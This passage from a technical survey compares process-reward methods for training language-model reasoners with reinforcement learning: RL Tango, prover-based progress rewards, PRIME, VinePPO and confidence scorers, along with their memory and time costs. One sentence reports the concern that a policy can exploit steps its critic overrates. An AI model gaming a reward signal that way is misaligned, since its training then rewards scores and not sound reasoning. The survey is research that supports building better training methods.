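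An ablation with smaller models froze the verifier on a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words. Accuracy stayed flat for the first 20 steps and finished below that of GRPO with no verifier. *RL Tango* attributes this to inaccurate step judgements, so the result shows that a poor verifier does damage when nothing improves it, but not how a good one would perform if frozen. When the generator was frozen instead, the verifier soon stopped improving, which supports the idea that each needs new material from the other.

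Tango calculates each step's advantage by summing the normalised judgements of all later steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the developers of PURE, another process-reward method, object to such sums because errors in the judgements also accumulate and the policy can exploit steps that the critic overrates. Tango limits the risk by reducing the weight of the step advantages from 0.1 to 0.001 during training.

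A critic can also be trained without the policy's samples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces from other models. Both traces in a pair ended in the correct answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged which was better reasoned. Using this model as an additional reward improved results by up to 3.9%. However, it rates the quality of the reasoning as a whole, not each step's contribution.

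### Measuring progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues argue that a progress reward should use the success rate of a different model from the one in training. They call this model the prover, $\mu$. Let $Q^\pi$ be the policy's chance of success after a step, $V^\pi$ its chance before the step, and $A^\mu$ the change in the prover's chance. A step's weight in the update is

$$Q^\pi+\alpha A^\mu$$

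If the prover is the policy itself, this becomes

$$Q^\pi+\alpha\,(Q^\pi-V^\pi)=(1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi-\alpha V^\pi$$

The last term is a baseline, so the average update has the same direction as with outcome rewards alone. Measuring progress under the same policy can still reduce noise, which is how VinePPO improves on PPO.

A useful prover has to meet two conditions. Its success rate must differ clearly between the steps the policy might write, and its ranking of those steps must not conflict too much with the policy's own chances of success from them. For an idealised update, Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on improvement that rises as the prover's success rates differ more and falls when the conflict is severe. Very strong and very weak provers both fail the first condition, because a very strong one can recover from almost any step and a very weak one never succeeds.

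One suggested prover makes $K$ attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any, so its chance of success is $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$. The table compares two possible steps on a hard question and two on an easier one.

| Policy's chance after each step | Difference for the policy | Difference for $K=4$ | Difference for $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00001 |

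More attempts help on the hard question but erase the difference on the easier one. When Setlur and colleagues used the scores to guide a search for solutions, $K=4$ worked better than 2 or 32. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover did better than using the policy as its own prover.

For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues trained a critic to predict the prover's progress and kept it fixed. For policies of both 2 and 9 billion parameters, accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone. Training also reached the accuracy of the outcome-only run about six times faster. The best prover for both policies was a supervised model with 2 billion parameters, which they soon outperformed. Setlur and colleagues expected further gains from updating the prover but didn't test this.

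These results don't show that the difference between prover and policy caused the gains. For the smaller policy, the best prover was an earlier version of the same model, and the runs didn't include a comparison with a critic that scored the current policy's own progress. Some of the gain could come from less noisy credit assignment.

The argument also depends on how the trainer assigns credit. Setlur and colleagues give each step only its own progress. If the trainer instead adds up progress from each step to the end of the attempt, the prover's intermediate values cancel. Its final value is the outcome, so the prover supplies only a baseline. PRIME adds up its rewards this way. Consistent with this, its training rewards were similar whether the reference model was the starting model or the latest policy. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also uses the previous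 policy as its reference, but trains the critic on pairs of attempts.

### Does the argument apply to confidence scores?

Setlur and colleagues' objection to measuring progress under the same policy doesn't directly apply to PACR, MIG or SHAPE. Those methods measure progress under a policy that has to stop and answer, which behaves differently from one that continues to reason. In Setlur and colleagues' terms, the live scorer is a weak prover built from the policy's own parameters, and whether it is a good one depends on the same two conditions.

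Early in a long derivation, it may fail both. Suppose one opening step starts a proof that the policy completes 90% of the time, and another eliminates some possible answers but leads to success only 50% of the time. A forced answer might be right 2% of the time after the first step and 25% after the second. The scorer would then give the second step a higher score, even though the first is more likely to lead to success. Near the end of the reasoning, the accuracy of forced answers should be closer to the eventual success rate.

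Memorised answers create the opposite problem, because the live scorer then resembles a prover that is too strong and succeeds after any step.

MIG's score correlates with eventual success, but that correlation was measured on prefixes pooled from many problems, so it doesn't show whether the score can rank the possible next steps from a single prefix. VinePPO's results show that a score can do well across prefixes and still fail to rank those steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues' test with five alternative steps would settle the question for confidence scores, and it needs only a trained policy and enough continuations.

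### What critics cost

According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, a value network for a 7-billion-parameter policy needs about 112 GB of memory, because it has to hold the optimiser's data as well as the model. The table compares this with scorers that use fewer resources. Its times come from different models and hardware, so they indicate only rough magnitudes.

| Scorer | Extra memory for a 7B policy | Extra time |
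|---|---|---|
| Live, answer probabilities (MIG) | No second model | 7% per update |
| Live, forced answers (SHAPE) | No second model | 17% more training resources with eight segments |
| Frozen copy | About 14 GB, or none if the KL penalty already uses it | Scoring only |
| Value network | About 112 GB | Scoring and training a second model |
| PRIME with a critic of equal size | About 112 GB, plus any separate reference model | About 18% with long attempts |
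| VinePPO | No second model | Steps up to twice as long as PPO's at 7B, five times at 1.1B |

A critic smaller than the policy may be enough. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRIME averaged 32.0% on six mathematics tests with a 3-billion-parameter critic, 32.6% with a 7-billion-parameter critic and 31.8% with a 14-billion-parameter critic. At the same memory per parameter, the smallest critic would need about 48 GB. Tango's verifier takes more compute to run than PRIME's critic because it generates a written assessment of every solution.

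Although VinePPO's steps are slower than PPO's, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one. But when Cui and colleagues trained the smaller model for 96 steps with both VinePPO and PRIME, VinePPO took 13.94 hours and reached 18.4% accuracy, while PRIME took 1.22 hours and reached 18.8%.
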